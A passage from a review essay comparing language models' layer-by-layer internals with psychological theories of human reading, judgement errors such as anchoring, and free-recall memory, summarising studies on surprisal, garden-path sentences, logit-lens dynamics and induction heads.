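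Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, found somewhat better support for the link. They tested 12 newer models on gaze data from people reading English as a second language. For each gaze measure, they averaged the depth of the layers, weighting layers with larger gains more heavily, on a scale where the last layer is 1. Total gaze time, which includes later returns to a word, had a greater average depth than first-pass gaze in all 12 models for readers with large vocabularies, and in 10 of the 12 for readers with small ones. But the differences averaged only 0.050 for the first group and 0.030 for the second.

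They also compared the two groups of readers. According to one theory of reading, people who struggle to recognise words compensate by relying more on context. If deeper layers make more use of context, first-pass gaze should match deeper layers in readers with small vocabularies than in the other group. It did in 10 of the 12 models, by an average of 0.024.

This suggests a rival linking hypothesis, in which depth corresponds to how much context a prediction uses rather than to time. As evidence, the preprint finds that surprisal from early layers resembles that of a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it, while surprisal from later layers increasingly resembles that of a strong language model. In the Maze task, people must check whether a word fits the sentence, so the task plausibly requires more context than ordinary reading.

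Simple word statistics might explain the success of early layers with very little psychological theory. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) describes earlier evidence that word frequency predicts reading time even after researchers account for a language model's surprisal. Adding frequency and bigram surprisal to the regression helps more as models get better at predicting text. Kuribayashi and colleagues included frequency in their baseline but not bigram surprisal, so early layers may have done well partly because they approximate statistics about pairs of words.

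### Are words that settle late read more slowly?

All these comparisons assign one layer to a whole dataset. Riccio and Maturo instead measured, for each word, how deep in the model its surprisal changes. They took the surprisal at every layer and calculated an average depth, weighted by the size of the change at each step:

D = Σ (depth of step × size of change) / Σ (size of change)

Consider two words in an invented model with four layers, whose steps have depths of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875:

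| | Surprisal before layer 1 | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early word | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.17 |
| Late word | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 0.83 |

Both words finish with a surprisal of 2, so surprisal theory predicts that people will read them equally fast if they are alike in length, frequency and other respects. If later layers correspond to extra work for the reader, people should take longer to read the late word.

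The researchers tested ten models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families on almost 82,000 words from eight English reading datasets. Their demanding baseline included bigram surprisal, final surprisal, the total change across layers and surprisal from the best single layer. They evaluated each regression on texts they had not used to fit it. People read late words and the words that followed them more slowly.

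However, adding D produced a gain of only 0.26 on the scale used above, about 2% of the gain from final surprisal. For GPT-2, the gain came almost entirely from one dataset, and for Pythia, from another. Treating the eight datasets as a sample from all possible ones gave an average gain of 0.07, which was not statistically significant.

Shuffling the order of the layers removed the pooled gain, and untrained networks showed no gain, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Other measures of timing did worse, and the depth at which a word's surprisal settles near its final value gave no gain.

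Riccio and Maturo offer two interpretations. A word might be harder to process because it needs more computation, which would add to surprisal theory. Alternatively, D might only help the regression estimate the reader's probabilities, which might differ from those at any single layer. An experiment that varied the computation while holding a word's probability fixed could distinguish between the two.

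*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) looks at change from word to word instead of from layer to layer. It measures how far a model's hidden state departs from the path of the states for the preceding words. In the Natural Stories corpus, this departure had almost no correlation with surprisal (0.044). Compared with predictable words that continued the path, predictable words that broke from it took about 0.8% longer to read, and surprising words that continued it took about 4% longer.

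### Similar predictions by different routes

If layers correspond to stages of human reading, different models should pass through similar stages. *surprisal is Not a Theory* examines three small models: GPT-2, Pythia-160M, and RoBERTa, which learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. The paper takes 3,085 sentence beginnings that people had completed with a word of their choice and uses the logit lens to track the probability of each human answer through the layers.

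At the last layer, GPT-2 and Pythia gave very similar probabilities, with a correlation of 0.92. But in Pythia the probabilities of the human answers rose gradually across the layers, while in GPT-2 and RoBERTa they changed sharply just before the output.

The researchers also counted how many of each layer's top ten guesses were real words. GPT-2's guesses were mostly words throughout, apart from a drop near the end. RoBERTa's were words in the early layers, word fragments and punctuation in the middle layers, and words again in the late layers. Few of Pythia's early guesses were words. For a sentence about the ecosystem of Easter Island, its guesses at layer 2 were nearly all strings of brackets and symbols.

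Some of this contrast may come from the lens. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, whereas Pythia uses two separate matrices, so Pythia's early states may hold information about the next word that its output matrix cannot decode.

Even so, the result limits what researchers can conclude from the layer study. Kuribayashi and colleagues found a similar trend in GPT-2 and Pythia, whose early layers fit gaze durations and button presses better than their later layers did. If models with such different histories share the trend, researchers cannot use it to identify one particular procedure that the models share with human readers.

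The human completions also matched the last layers best in all three models. This agrees with the Maze results, since people who complete a sentence can take their time and use all of it. However, the comparison again does not separate the effect of time from the effect of context.

### Garden-path sentences

Surprisal theory fails most clearly on sentences that lead the reader into a wrong interpretation, such as "While the chef cooked the chicken escaped from its coop." Most people first take the chicken to be what the chef cooked, and have to reconsider at "escaped". A comma after "cooked" prevents the mistake. The garden-path effect is the extra time people spend on "escaped", and sometimes on the next words, when the comma is missing.

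*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) describes the usual test. Researchers first use ordinary sentences from the same experiment to estimate how much reading time increases with each unit of surprisal. They then use this rate to predict reading times for the garden-path sentences. If surprisal fully explains reading difficulty, the same rate should hold for both kinds of sentence.

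Suppose the rate is 4 milliseconds per unit of surprisal, and that "escaped" has a surprisal of 9 without the comma and 4 with it. The theory then predicts a slowdown of 20 milliseconds. If people actually slow down by 100 milliseconds, the surprisals would have to differ by 25, so removing the comma would have to make "escaped" about 70 billion times less probable.

In 2024 Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues published such a test with 2,000 participants. Surprisal from two kinds of language model greatly underestimated how much garden-path sentences slowed readers, and it failed to predict which types people would find hardest. The second failure is more serious because no change in the assumed slowdown per unit of surprisal could fix it.

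Defenders of the theory can still blame the models' probabilities. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) fine-tunes models on human reading times so that the times calculated from their surprisal come closer to the real ones, then tests them on data not used in training. Success would show that some set of probabilities can account for garden-path effects, but not that readers have those probabilities. The theory also becomes much harder to refute if its defenders can choose the probabilities to fit the reading times.

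Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, propose replacing surprisal as the measure of difficulty in garden-path sentences. Hale introduced surprisal theory in 2001. Their model keeps a set of possible syntactic trees, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities after every word. In Levy's derivation, the size of the update equals the word's surprisal because the structures include the words. Zhou and colleagues measure the change in the trees alone, ignoring which words fill them. The change is therefore small for an unusual word that fits the expected structure and large for a common word that overturns it. This measure fitted reading times on garden-path sentences better than surprisal did.

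The layers that best predict reading times also seem to vary with the difficulty of the sentence. According to Hayakawa and Saggion, a 2026 follow-up study by Kuribayashi and colleagues found that shallow layers predicted reading times better for natural reading, and deeper layers did better for sentences with challenging syntax. Riccio and Maturo report that the change in probability between the first and last layers also improved the study's predictions for garden-path sentences. Self-paced reading times can therefore match shallow or deep layers depending on the sentence, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed correspondence between layers and milliseconds.

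In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) looked for the internal features that determine which reading of a garden-path sentence a model favours. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often tell what a feature responds to.

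Psychologists have long disagreed about whether readers consider one interpretation at a time or several in parallel. In the models, most active features supported one reading while some supported the other, so the models gave weight to both. This parallel processing might help explain why surprisal underestimates readers' difficulty. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* considers whether people and models differ in how many interpretations they maintain. A reader who has dropped the correct interpretation must rebuild it at "escaped", whereas a model that still gives it some weight only needs to shift probability towards it.

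Many of the important features concerned syntax, but others reflected shortcuts unrelated to it. Hanna and Mueller also found that the models did not reuse these features when they later answered questions about the sentence. A model's correct answer about who cooked what is therefore poor evidence about how it processed the sentence word by word.

### Memory for earlier words

Surprisal theory concerns expectations, but readers also have to remember what came before. When people reading English reach a verb, they need to recall its subject, which may be many words back. Cue-based theories of memory hold that the verb prompts a search for a word with the right features, and that similar words interfere with this search, much as extra facts about a person interfere with recall in the fan effect.

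Retrieving the wrong noun as a verb's subject should make some ungrammatical sentences faster to read. In "The label on the bottles were torn", the plural verb "were" doesn't agree with its singular subject, "label", but it does match "bottles". A reader who sometimes retrieves "bottles" by mistake will often miss the error, and so should read "were" faster than in "The label on the bottle were torn", where neither noun is plural. Experiments with people have found this speed-up.

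Soo Hyun Ryu and Richard Lewis looked for the same effect in GPT-2 in 2021. The model gave the incorrect verb a lower surprisal when the distracting noun matched it in number, as the theory predicts. They also measured how widely the model spread its attention, using entropy:

H = −Σ a × ln(a)

Here each a is the share of attention given to one earlier word. If 90% goes to "label" and 10% to "bottles", the entropy is 0.33, compared with 0.69 for an even split. GPT-2's attention was more spread out when a similar distractor was present, which resembles a memory search with two partial matches. Researchers usually specify the memory cues by hand in psychological models of this process, whereas GPT-2 learned whatever it used from predicting text.

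But the surprisal result has a simpler explanation. People make this mistake when they write, so "were" is more common after "The label on the bottles" than after "The label on the bottle". Even a perfect predictor with no memory trouble would therefore find "were" less surprising after "bottles". This doesn't explain the attention result, but that result is only a correlation. To test whether interference causes the effect, researchers could block attention from the verb to "bottles" and see whether the difference in surprisal disappears.

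Yair Lakretz and colleagues did use interventions, on an older kind of network called an LSTM, which reads one word at a time and carries a fixed number of values forward as its memory. In 2019 they found that just two of the network's units stored most of the long-distance information about whether a subject was singular or plural. One unit handled singular subjects and the other plural ones, and removing either made the network perform worse on sentences that needed it. Other units, which tracked the structure of the sentence, partly controlled when these two stored and released the information.

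This mechanism led to a prediction about people. In "The dogs that the boy near the trees chases bark", the network's number units can't store the singular of "boy" while they hold the plural of "dogs", so the network should make mistakes on "chases". A theory based only on distance would predict more trouble with "bark", which is further from its subject.

Lakretz and colleagues (2021) asked Italian speakers to spot agreement errors in sentences with nested structures of this kind. The speakers' mistakes followed much the same pattern as the network's. But when other words separated the inner verb from its subject, people still did better than chance on that verb, while the network did worse than chance. People's memory for grammatical number therefore cannot be as limited as the network's, even if they make errors in similar places.

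The prediction came from a bottleneck in the LSTM's memory. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, can attend directly to "boy" when it reaches "chases", so it may not have the same bottleneck. Researchers would have to discover how a transformer keeps track of grammatical number before they could derive a comparable prediction from it.

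## Do judgement errors show up in the layers as psychologists would expect?

A reader of a garden-path sentence starts with one interpretation and has to replace it. Many psychologists think errors of judgement arise in a similar way. When people try to name the capital of Illinois, Chicago may come to mind first, and they have to set it aside to answer "Springfield".

Dual-process theories explain this with two kinds of thinking, which Daniel Kahneman popularised as System 1 and System 2. System 1 is fast, automatic and associative, while System 2 is slow and effortful and can follow rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) traces the modern theories to Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans's work in the 1970s, and notes that they remain controversial. In Evans's later theory, a fast process first selects what to attend to and a slower one then reasons about it, whereas in Steven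 Sloman's, an associative system and a rule-based system can work at the same time.

Theories that say the steps of a judgement happen in a fixed order give the clearest prediction about a language model. If later layers correspond to later steps, the tempting answer should score higher than the correct one in the earlier layers and lower in the later layers.

However, an early lead for the wrong answer does not require two systems. One process that gathers evidence in stages would produce the same pattern. For example, if the link between Illinois and its largest city becomes available in earlier layers than the information that the question is about capitals, Chicago will lead at first and then lose.

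### Measuring a change of mind

Hu and colleagues looked for this pattern in the whale experiment and in several other tasks. They tested 20 open models, of which 18 were language models and two were vision models, in six domains:

| Domain | Example | Correct answer | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities, recall | "The capital of Illinois is" | Springfield | Chicago |
| Capital cities, recognition | The same question, with both cities named first | Springfield | Chicago |
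| Animals | "A whale is a type of" | mammal | fish |
| Gender cues | "The nurse is somebody's grandfather. The nurse is a" | man | woman |
| Syllogisms | An argument with a believable conclusion that does not follow | invalid | valid |
| Object recognition | A distorted picture of a chair | chair | None |

The nurse example is invented to illustrate the format. In the five text domains, the researchers compared items like these with items that had no tempting wrong answer, such as the salmon or a valid argument with a believable conclusion.

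At each layer, they used the logit lens to read the log-odds of the correct answer over the tempting one, which are negative when the tempting answer is ahead. Here is an invented series for a model with four layers:

| Layer | Log-odds | Which answer is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | Tempting, 1.6 times as probable |
| 2 | −2.0 | Tempting, 7.4 times as probable |
| 3 | −0.3 | Tempting, 1.3 times as probable |
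| 4 | +1.2 | Correct, 3.3 times as probable |

The change of mind is the tempting answer's largest lead before the correct answer overtakes it. Here it is 2.0, at layer 2. The time to decision is the settling layer, from which the correct answer stays ahead. Here it is layer 4, and it would still be layer 4 if the log-odds at layer 1 were +0.5, because the correct answer would lose that early lead.

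The two measures overlap, since any early lead for the wrong answer also delays the decision. But the time to decision doesn't depend on the size of the lead. If the log-odds at layer 2 were −0.1 instead of −2.0, the decision would still come at layer 4, while the change of mind would shrink to 0.5.

### Where the pattern appeared

In the two capital-city tasks and the animal task, models' answers shifted more across layers for items with a tempting wrong answer, as the theory predicts. This pattern was strongest in mid-sized models and did not appear in the gender-cue or syllogism tasks.

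*Linking forward-pass dynamics in Transformers and real-time human processing* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the layers of three Llama-2 models in more detail. On the capital-city questions, the models favoured the larger city in the middle layers and shifted towards the correct one in later layers. The animal task showed less competition between answers, and only six of its 19 animals are untypical of their category.

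If the early lead came from word frequency, the rival explanation raised earlier for "fish", we would expect these two exceptions. In the syllogism task, "valid" is the right answer for half of the arguments that conflict with people's beliefs and half of those that agree with them, so a general bias towards either word cancels out. The gender items also use the same two answers, "man" and "woman", whether or not the cue fits the stereotype. But in the capital-city task, the tempting answer is usually the more famous city, and so probably the more common word.

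In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens on four open models and found independent evidence that early layers favour common words. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer but only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of those early guesses. But the most common tokens are words such as "the", so this result does not establish that Chicago ranks above Springfield for the same reason.

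Hu and colleagues also measured the probabilities of both cities after the words "The capital" alone, with no mention of a state, which could help settle the question. If Chicago led Springfield by just as much without the state, the mention of Illinois would not explain its lead. They plotted these control values but left them out of their statistical analyses.

The failure on syllogisms has another possible explanation. The three Llama-2 models performed at about chance on them, and a model that cannot distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones has no correct answer to replace the tempting one. The syllogisms are therefore a poor test of the theory for those models.

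Gupta and colleagues also found a two-stage process unrelated to intuition. When a model answered a multiple-choice question, its earlier layers moved all the permitted answers to the top of the ranking, and its later layers selected one. To test this, the researchers took a hidden state from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" and inserted it while the model was working on a question with the answers A to D. The model still replied with a letter when they inserted the state at an early layer, but replied "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it at a late one.

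In the "positive" or "negative" task, the models also leaned towards "positive" until the last layer, on average. A model with a similar default towards "valid" would seem to revise its answer on every invalid argument, whether or not the conclusion was believable. The comparison with non-tempting items therefore matters more than the early lead.

### Overtaking or overruling?

In many dual-process theories, System 2 has to hold back the tempting answer, here Chicago. But the correct answer, Springfield, could also win just by gaining more support. To distinguish these possibilities, Hu and colleagues applied the lens to what each layer added to the hidden state. They found layers that favoured the correct answer mainly by raising its support, but none that did so mainly by lowering support for the tempting one.

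*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes something closer to suppression in a 28-layer model told not to use a particular word. When the model avoided the word, its probability rose until about layer 25 and then fell. When the model used the word anyway, the probability kept rising. Without the instruction, the probability rose almost identically in both groups of prompts, so the later fall seems to depend on the instruction. The capital-city task is different because the model has to infer that the tempting answer is wrong, rather than being told explicitly to avoid it.

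### Predicting people's accuracy and speed

If the same items are hard for people and models for similar reasons, the way a model's answer changes across its layers should help predict human responses. To test this, Hu and colleagues added one layer measure at a time to the earlier baseline of four output properties: the model's overall uncertainty, the correct answer's rank, its log probability, and its lead over the tempting answer. In the first version of the study, they judged the improvement by the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a better fit but penalises each extra predictor.

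For recall, 56 people typed the capitals while the researchers recorded every keystroke. Measures of how the correct city gained support across the layers most improved predictions of accuracy. Measures that compared the correct city with the tempting one most improved predictions of how often people pressed backspace, which may reflect second thoughts.

In the recognition task, 41 people chose between the two cities on a screen. The researchers had predicted that the comparative measures would matter more in this task because people could see both options. Those measures gave the largest improvements for both accuracy and response time. This is better evidence than a general improvement would be, because the researchers predicted which kind of measure would work for which task.

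The human data for the animals came from an earlier experiment that tracked 108 people's mouse movements as they chose a category. A person who is drawn to "fish" may start to move towards it before turning to "mammal". The layer measures improved predictions most for response time and for when the mouse accelerated fastest. They helped less with accuracy, which was almost perfect.

The results for syllogisms were inconsistent. With the smallest Llama-2 model, a layer measure improved predictions of both accuracy and response time on arguments that conflicted with belief. With the middle-sized model, no measure helped, and with the largest, the measures helped predict response time but not accuracy.

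The statistics probably overstate the strength of the evidence from the animals. Each model measure has only 19 values, one per animal. The baseline includes every interaction between its four predictors, so it can use up to 16 coefficients to fit the differences between those animals. The regression also allowed for differences between participants but not for unexplained differences between animals, so adding participants would make an improvement look more certain even if the number of animals stayed the same.

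Layer measures also predicted human responses to distorted pictures, a task with no particular tempting answer. In the larger vision model, total uncertainty across layers significantly improved predictions of accuracy in 94% of comparisons and of response time in 71%. Layer measures can therefore predict human responses even without a tempting answer to overcome, and they may capture a more general kind of difficulty. Hu and colleagues say their results offer prediction but "not yet" explanation.

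### Is System 2 in the written reasoning?

A model's written reasoning may be a better counterpart to slow, deliberate thought than its later layers. If so, a model should make fewer intuitive errors when it reasons for longer. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with seven models, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on 30 management decisions covering six biases. Each decision had two versions, one neutral and one with an irrelevant feature that sways people.

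Reasoning models were no less biased than matched models that did not reason, and bias did not reliably fall with longer reasoning. But the models often reasoned only briefly. GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 tokens whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192, and Claude averaged at most 620. The experiment therefore doesn't show what effect much longer reasoning would have.

Kraishan's results also raise a problem for the comparison with people, because only one of the six biases went in the human direction. That was anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Four of the others leaned the opposite way in all seven models, although the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing, in which people respond differently to the same choice when it is described as a gain or a loss. Researchers cannot use a model that lacks a human bias to test whether deliberation overcomes that bias,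 so anchoring is the most promising of the six to examine more closely inside the models.

### Why do people anchor?

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people a number from a wheel of fortune, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Psychologists often divide the difference between the estimates by the difference between the numbers shown, called anchors, which gives an anchoring index of 20/55, or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did.

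Anchoring has two main explanations. According to the theory of insufficient adjustment, people start from the anchor and move towards a plausible answer, but stop too soon. In dual-process terms, the starting point is automatic and the adjustment takes effort. According to the theory of selective accessibility, people who consider whether the answer might be 65% recall facts that fit a high number, and those facts influence their estimate. A simpler possibility is that seeing a number makes similar numbers come to mind more easily, whatever the question.

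Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measured anchoring in the output probabilities of six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. The prompts copied the structure of the 1974 experiment but asked about other groups of countries. For each prompt, Valencia-Clavijo computed the probability of every answer from 0% to 100%, rescaled these to add up to 1, and took the average answer:

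expected estimate = Σ i × p(i%)

The expected estimate was usually higher after the high anchor. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift across models was about 7 percentage points, or an anchoring index of 0.13. Llama-2-7B varied most, and on some questions its estimate was lower after the high anchor.

To measure the anchor's contribution, Valencia-Clavijo divided the prompt into four parts: the scene, the comparison question, the request for an estimate, and the anchor. The other three parts can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. The anchor's Banzhaf value is the average change in the log probability of an answer when the anchor is added to each combination.

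These values often did not match the shifts in the estimates. In GPT-Neo-125M, the high anchor usually raised the estimate but had a lower Banzhaf value than the low anchor. One reason may be that the study averages the values over all 101 answers. Suppose that a high anchor doubled the probability of every answer above 50% and halved that of every answer below it. The expected estimate would rise sharply, but the changes in log probability would cancel out. The average therefore measures whether the anchor makes percentages in general more probable, not whether it favours percentages near the anchor.

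The method does not examine the model's internals, and Valencia-Clavijo does not claim to have found a mechanism. The prompts present the anchor twice, once in the scene and once in the comparison question. The overall result therefore cannot show whether a shift comes from considering the anchor as a possible answer, as selective accessibility proposes, or simply from the number alone.

### Tracing the anchor through the model

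In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) looked for the connections that carry the anchor's influence. They used 100 estimation questions from earlier anchoring research and gave each one nine possible answers, including the true value, a low anchor and a high anchor. Before each question, they added an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine that had stopped on one of the anchors. In the control version, they replaced the anchor with a string of X's that had the same number of tokens.

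They tested a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, each before and after training to follow instructions. They measured the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer equal to the anchor. The anchor reduced this difference in every model, by 0.12 to 7.10 on average, depending on the model and the anchor.

The researchers then estimated how much each attention head, feed-forward network and connection between them contributed to the reduction. To check the estimates, they kept the control version's activity in the highest-ranked parts and used the anchored version's activity everywhere else. Suppose the logit difference is 4 without the anchor and 1 with it. If keeping 5% of the connections gives a difference of 3.4, those connections account for (3.4 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 80%, of the reduction.

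The best method for ranking connections averaged between 0.92 and 0.97 across selections of different sizes, where 1 is perfect. The same method averaged between 0.60 and 0.71 when applied to whole components. The anchor's influence therefore seems to depend on particular routes between components, although connections may also score higher because they allow a finer selection.

Low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their top 5% of connections, and connections identified with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. More of the influence was in the middle and late layers in Qwen, and in the earlier layers in Llama. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, had found the effect mainly in early layers, but that now seems specific to some models rather than true of anchoring in general.

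This is much stronger evidence about where anchoring happens than output probabilities can provide, but it does not test either psychological theory. Owusu and colleagues never asked the model to compare the answer with the anchor, the step that triggers the search for matching facts in selective accessibility. They also did not follow the estimate through the layers to see whether it started at the anchor and moved away.

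A model might also favour the anchor simply because the same number appears among the options. Such copying would explain why low and high anchors share so many connections, but not why the instruction-trained Qwen model shifted away from the anchor when the researchers reduced the options to two. They could test copying more directly by leaving the anchor out of the options and checking whether nearby numbers still became more likely.

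Huang and colleagues come closer to testing the theories because they separated two kinds of anchor. In one task, the model first judged whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then estimated the number. In the other, it read an unrelated number before a question, such as a slot-machine result before a question about a pelican's weight. Among the larger models, the comparison affected more questions than the unrelated number did (37% versus 13% for GPT-4o, and 33% versus 5% for a large Qwen3 reasoning model). In the two smallest models, the unrelated number affected more questions than the comparison did.

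The result for larger models is what selective accessibility predicts. But the two tasks used different questions and different thresholds for counting an effect. A model might also reasonably treat 2,500 as a hint, since people seldom ask whether a quantity is above or below an absurd number.

Researchers could test insufficient adjustment by reading the expected estimate at every layer. It should start near the anchor and move towards the estimate the model gives without one. If it started near the unanchored estimate and moved towards the anchor, the theory would fail for that model. To test selective accessibility, they could save the hidden states for "fjords in Norway" from a prompt with a high anchor and insert them into a prompt with no anchor. If the anchor had changed which facts those states carried, the estimate should rise. They would also have to check that the states did not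 simply carry the anchor.

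## Do models remember and learn as theories of human memory and learning predict?

The theories of memory described so far concern interference, as when a reader confuses two nouns that could both be the subject of a verb. Other theories try to explain the order in which people recall things. Psychologists study this with free recall, in which people read a list of unrelated words one at a time and then say as many as they can remember, in any order.

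When people recall a list of words in any order they like, they tend to go from one word to one of its neighbours on the list, which psychologists call contiguity. If the list is "cat, lamp, river, coin, bread" and someone has just recalled "river", the next word is likely to be "lamp" or "coin". "Coin" is the more likely of the two because people tend to move forward through the list, a tendency called forward asymmetry.

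Researchers describe each step by its lag, the number of places in the list from the word just recalled to the next one recalled. Going from "river" to "coin" is a lag of +1, and going to "lamp" is a lag of −1. People's most common lag is +1, followed by −1, +2 and −2, so a graph of how often each lag occurs peaks at +1 and falls off on both sides.

### A slowly drifting context

The context maintenance and retrieval model, or CMR, is an influential explanation of this curve. It assumes that people carry a mental context, a fading record of recent words and of whatever was in their minds before the list began. Each new word changes the context a little:

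new context = ρ × old context + β × the word's own context

The drift rate β sets how much the new word contributes, and ρ = √(1 − β²) keeps the size of the context at 1. The person's memory links each word to the context just before it.

If β is 0.6, then ρ is 0.8. Suppose also that each word's own context is just the word itself. The five words then have these contexts in memory, where "start" stands for whatever was in mind before the list:

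| Word | Context linked to it |
|---|---|
| cat | 1.00 start |
| lamp | 0.60 cat + 0.80 start |
| river | 0.48 cat + 0.60 lamp + 0.64 start |
| coin | 0.38 cat + 0.48 lamp + 0.60 river + 0.51 start |
| bread | 0.31 cat + 0.38 lamp + 0.48 river + 0.60 coin + 0.41 start |

Recalling "river" brings back both the word and the context linked to it. Each is a cue for other words, and the cue is stronger the more it overlaps with their contexts. To calculate the overlap, we multiply the corresponding numbers and add the results. For the contexts of "river" and "lamp", this gives 0.48 × 0.60 + 0.64 × 0.80 = 0.80.

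| Word | Lag | Overlap with "river" itself | Overlap with the context of "river" | Combined, weighted 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | −2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| lamp | −1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| coin | +1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| bread | +2 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The context of "river" supports earlier and later words equally, which produces contiguity. "River" itself is part of the context only for the words that came after it, which produces forward asymmetry. With these weights, the combined scores have the same order as people's choices: +1, −1, +2, −2. For simplicity, the example ignores any context left over from earlier in the recall.

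Faster drift makes the curve sharper. If β is 1, each word completely replaces the old context. With the word itself as the only cue, CMR then recalls the whole list in its original order.

### Induction heads

Language models contain attention heads, called induction heads, that do something similar. An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a prompt contains "light cat table water" and later "light cat", an induction head makes "table" more likely as the next word. These heads contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from its prompt without changes to its weights.

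An induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer, and researchers have found two ways the pair can work. In K-composition, the earlier head labels each token with the one before it, so a "table" that follows "cat" carries the label "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head attends to the token with that label, "table". In Q-composition, the earlier head attends to the first "cat" and copies its position, say 2, to the second "cat". The induction head then attends to the token at position 3, which is "table".

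Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, showed that CMR has much the same structure as Q-composition. In CMR, a recalled word retrieves its context, much as the earlier head retrieves a position, and the context then leads to the next word. The researchers also rewrote the first of these steps as a form of attention:

retrieved context = Σ (match between the recalled word and word i) × (context linked to word i)

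An attention head computes the same kind of weighted sum, but applies softmax to the matches first. A transformer can also give every token its position at once, whereas CMR has to build its context one word at a time.

Ji-An and colleagues looked for the human curve by giving models 100 common words in random order, then the same sequence again. They measured how strongly each word in the second copy attended to the words around its first appearance. Several induction heads in GPT-2 showed both contiguity and forward asymmetry.

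They then fitted CMR's parameters to each head's curve. Across 12 models with up to 12 billion parameters, the average error for the strongest induction heads was between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on how many heads they included. A bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters had an error of 0.97 to 1.00. The best-fitting drift rates were in a similar range to those for people.

The comparison with the bell curve may make CMR look better than it should. The error measure divides by the variance of the attention scores, so a flat line at the average would apparently score about 1. The bell curve therefore seems to have fit no better than a flat line, even though a narrow bell curve centred on +1 should fit a single peak almost perfectly. CMR is also flexible enough to fit a head that attended mainly to the earlier copy itself, at lag 0, which induction heads do not do.

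The human-like slopes were in the attention scores before softmax. Softmax exaggerates differences between scores. If a head's score is 10 at lag +1 and 6 at lag +2, softmax gives the word at lag +1 about 55 times as much attention as the word at lag +2. A head whose scores slope gently can therefore copy almost entirely from one word. In the GPT-2 head that best matched the definition of an induction head, most of the attention after softmax went to lag +1.

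Ji-An and colleagues tested whether the CMR-like heads matter for in-context learning by removing the 10% of heads that CMR fitted best and giving the models ordinary web text. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In most models, removing these heads reduced this advantage more than removing the same number of randomly chosen heads did. But the researchers caution that these heads may contribute through some property other than their human-like curve. For example, a head that only copied the next word would also help a model predict repeated phrases.

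A head can show the human curve without using the route that resembles CMR, because the curve shows where the head attends, and that could be the same under K-composition and Q-composition. Researchers could tell the two apart by blocking each word in the first copy from attending to the word before it. K-composition would then fail because "table" would no longer carry the label "cat", while Q-composition would still work. Ji-An and colleagues say it is unclear whether CMR describes the mechanism in larger transformers.

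### Does the curve reach the output?

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) ran a more precise test by measuring output probabilities. They gave models 500 common words in random order, repeated a word from the middle of the list, and recorded the probability of each remaining word as the next token. They averaged the results over 5,000 shufflings because words such as "blue" and "sky" are associated wherever they appear in the list.

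They tested Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each before and after training to follow instructions. Five of the eight models had a clear peak at lag +1, but none had the gradual slopes seen in people. The original Mistral model was most likely to repeat the word, and both Llama models had almost flat curves. Some models gave slightly more probability to words near the end of the list, which people also tend to remember well.

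Most of the peaks were small. Dividing all the probability evenly among the 500 words would give each 0.2%, and the instruction-trained Qwen model gave the next word only about 0.4%. The prompt did not ask for recall, and one repeated word is little reason to expect the rest of the list to follow.

Bajaj and colleagues then removed induction heads, starting with the strongest, and compared the effect with removing heads at random from outside the 300 strongest. The table shows the probability at lag +1 for the five models with a clear peak there:

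| Model | 1 induction head removed | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.121% | 0.034% | 0.274% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.764% | 0.206% | 0.478% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-trained | 4.300% | 1.424% | 6.869% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-trained | 0.417% | 0.018% | 0.589% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-trained | 0.354% | 0.157% | 1.436% |

In four of these models, removing induction heads lowered the peak while removing random heads raised it, perhaps because some other heads normally suppress copying. But in the original Gemma model, removing 100 heads of either kind nearly eliminated the peak.

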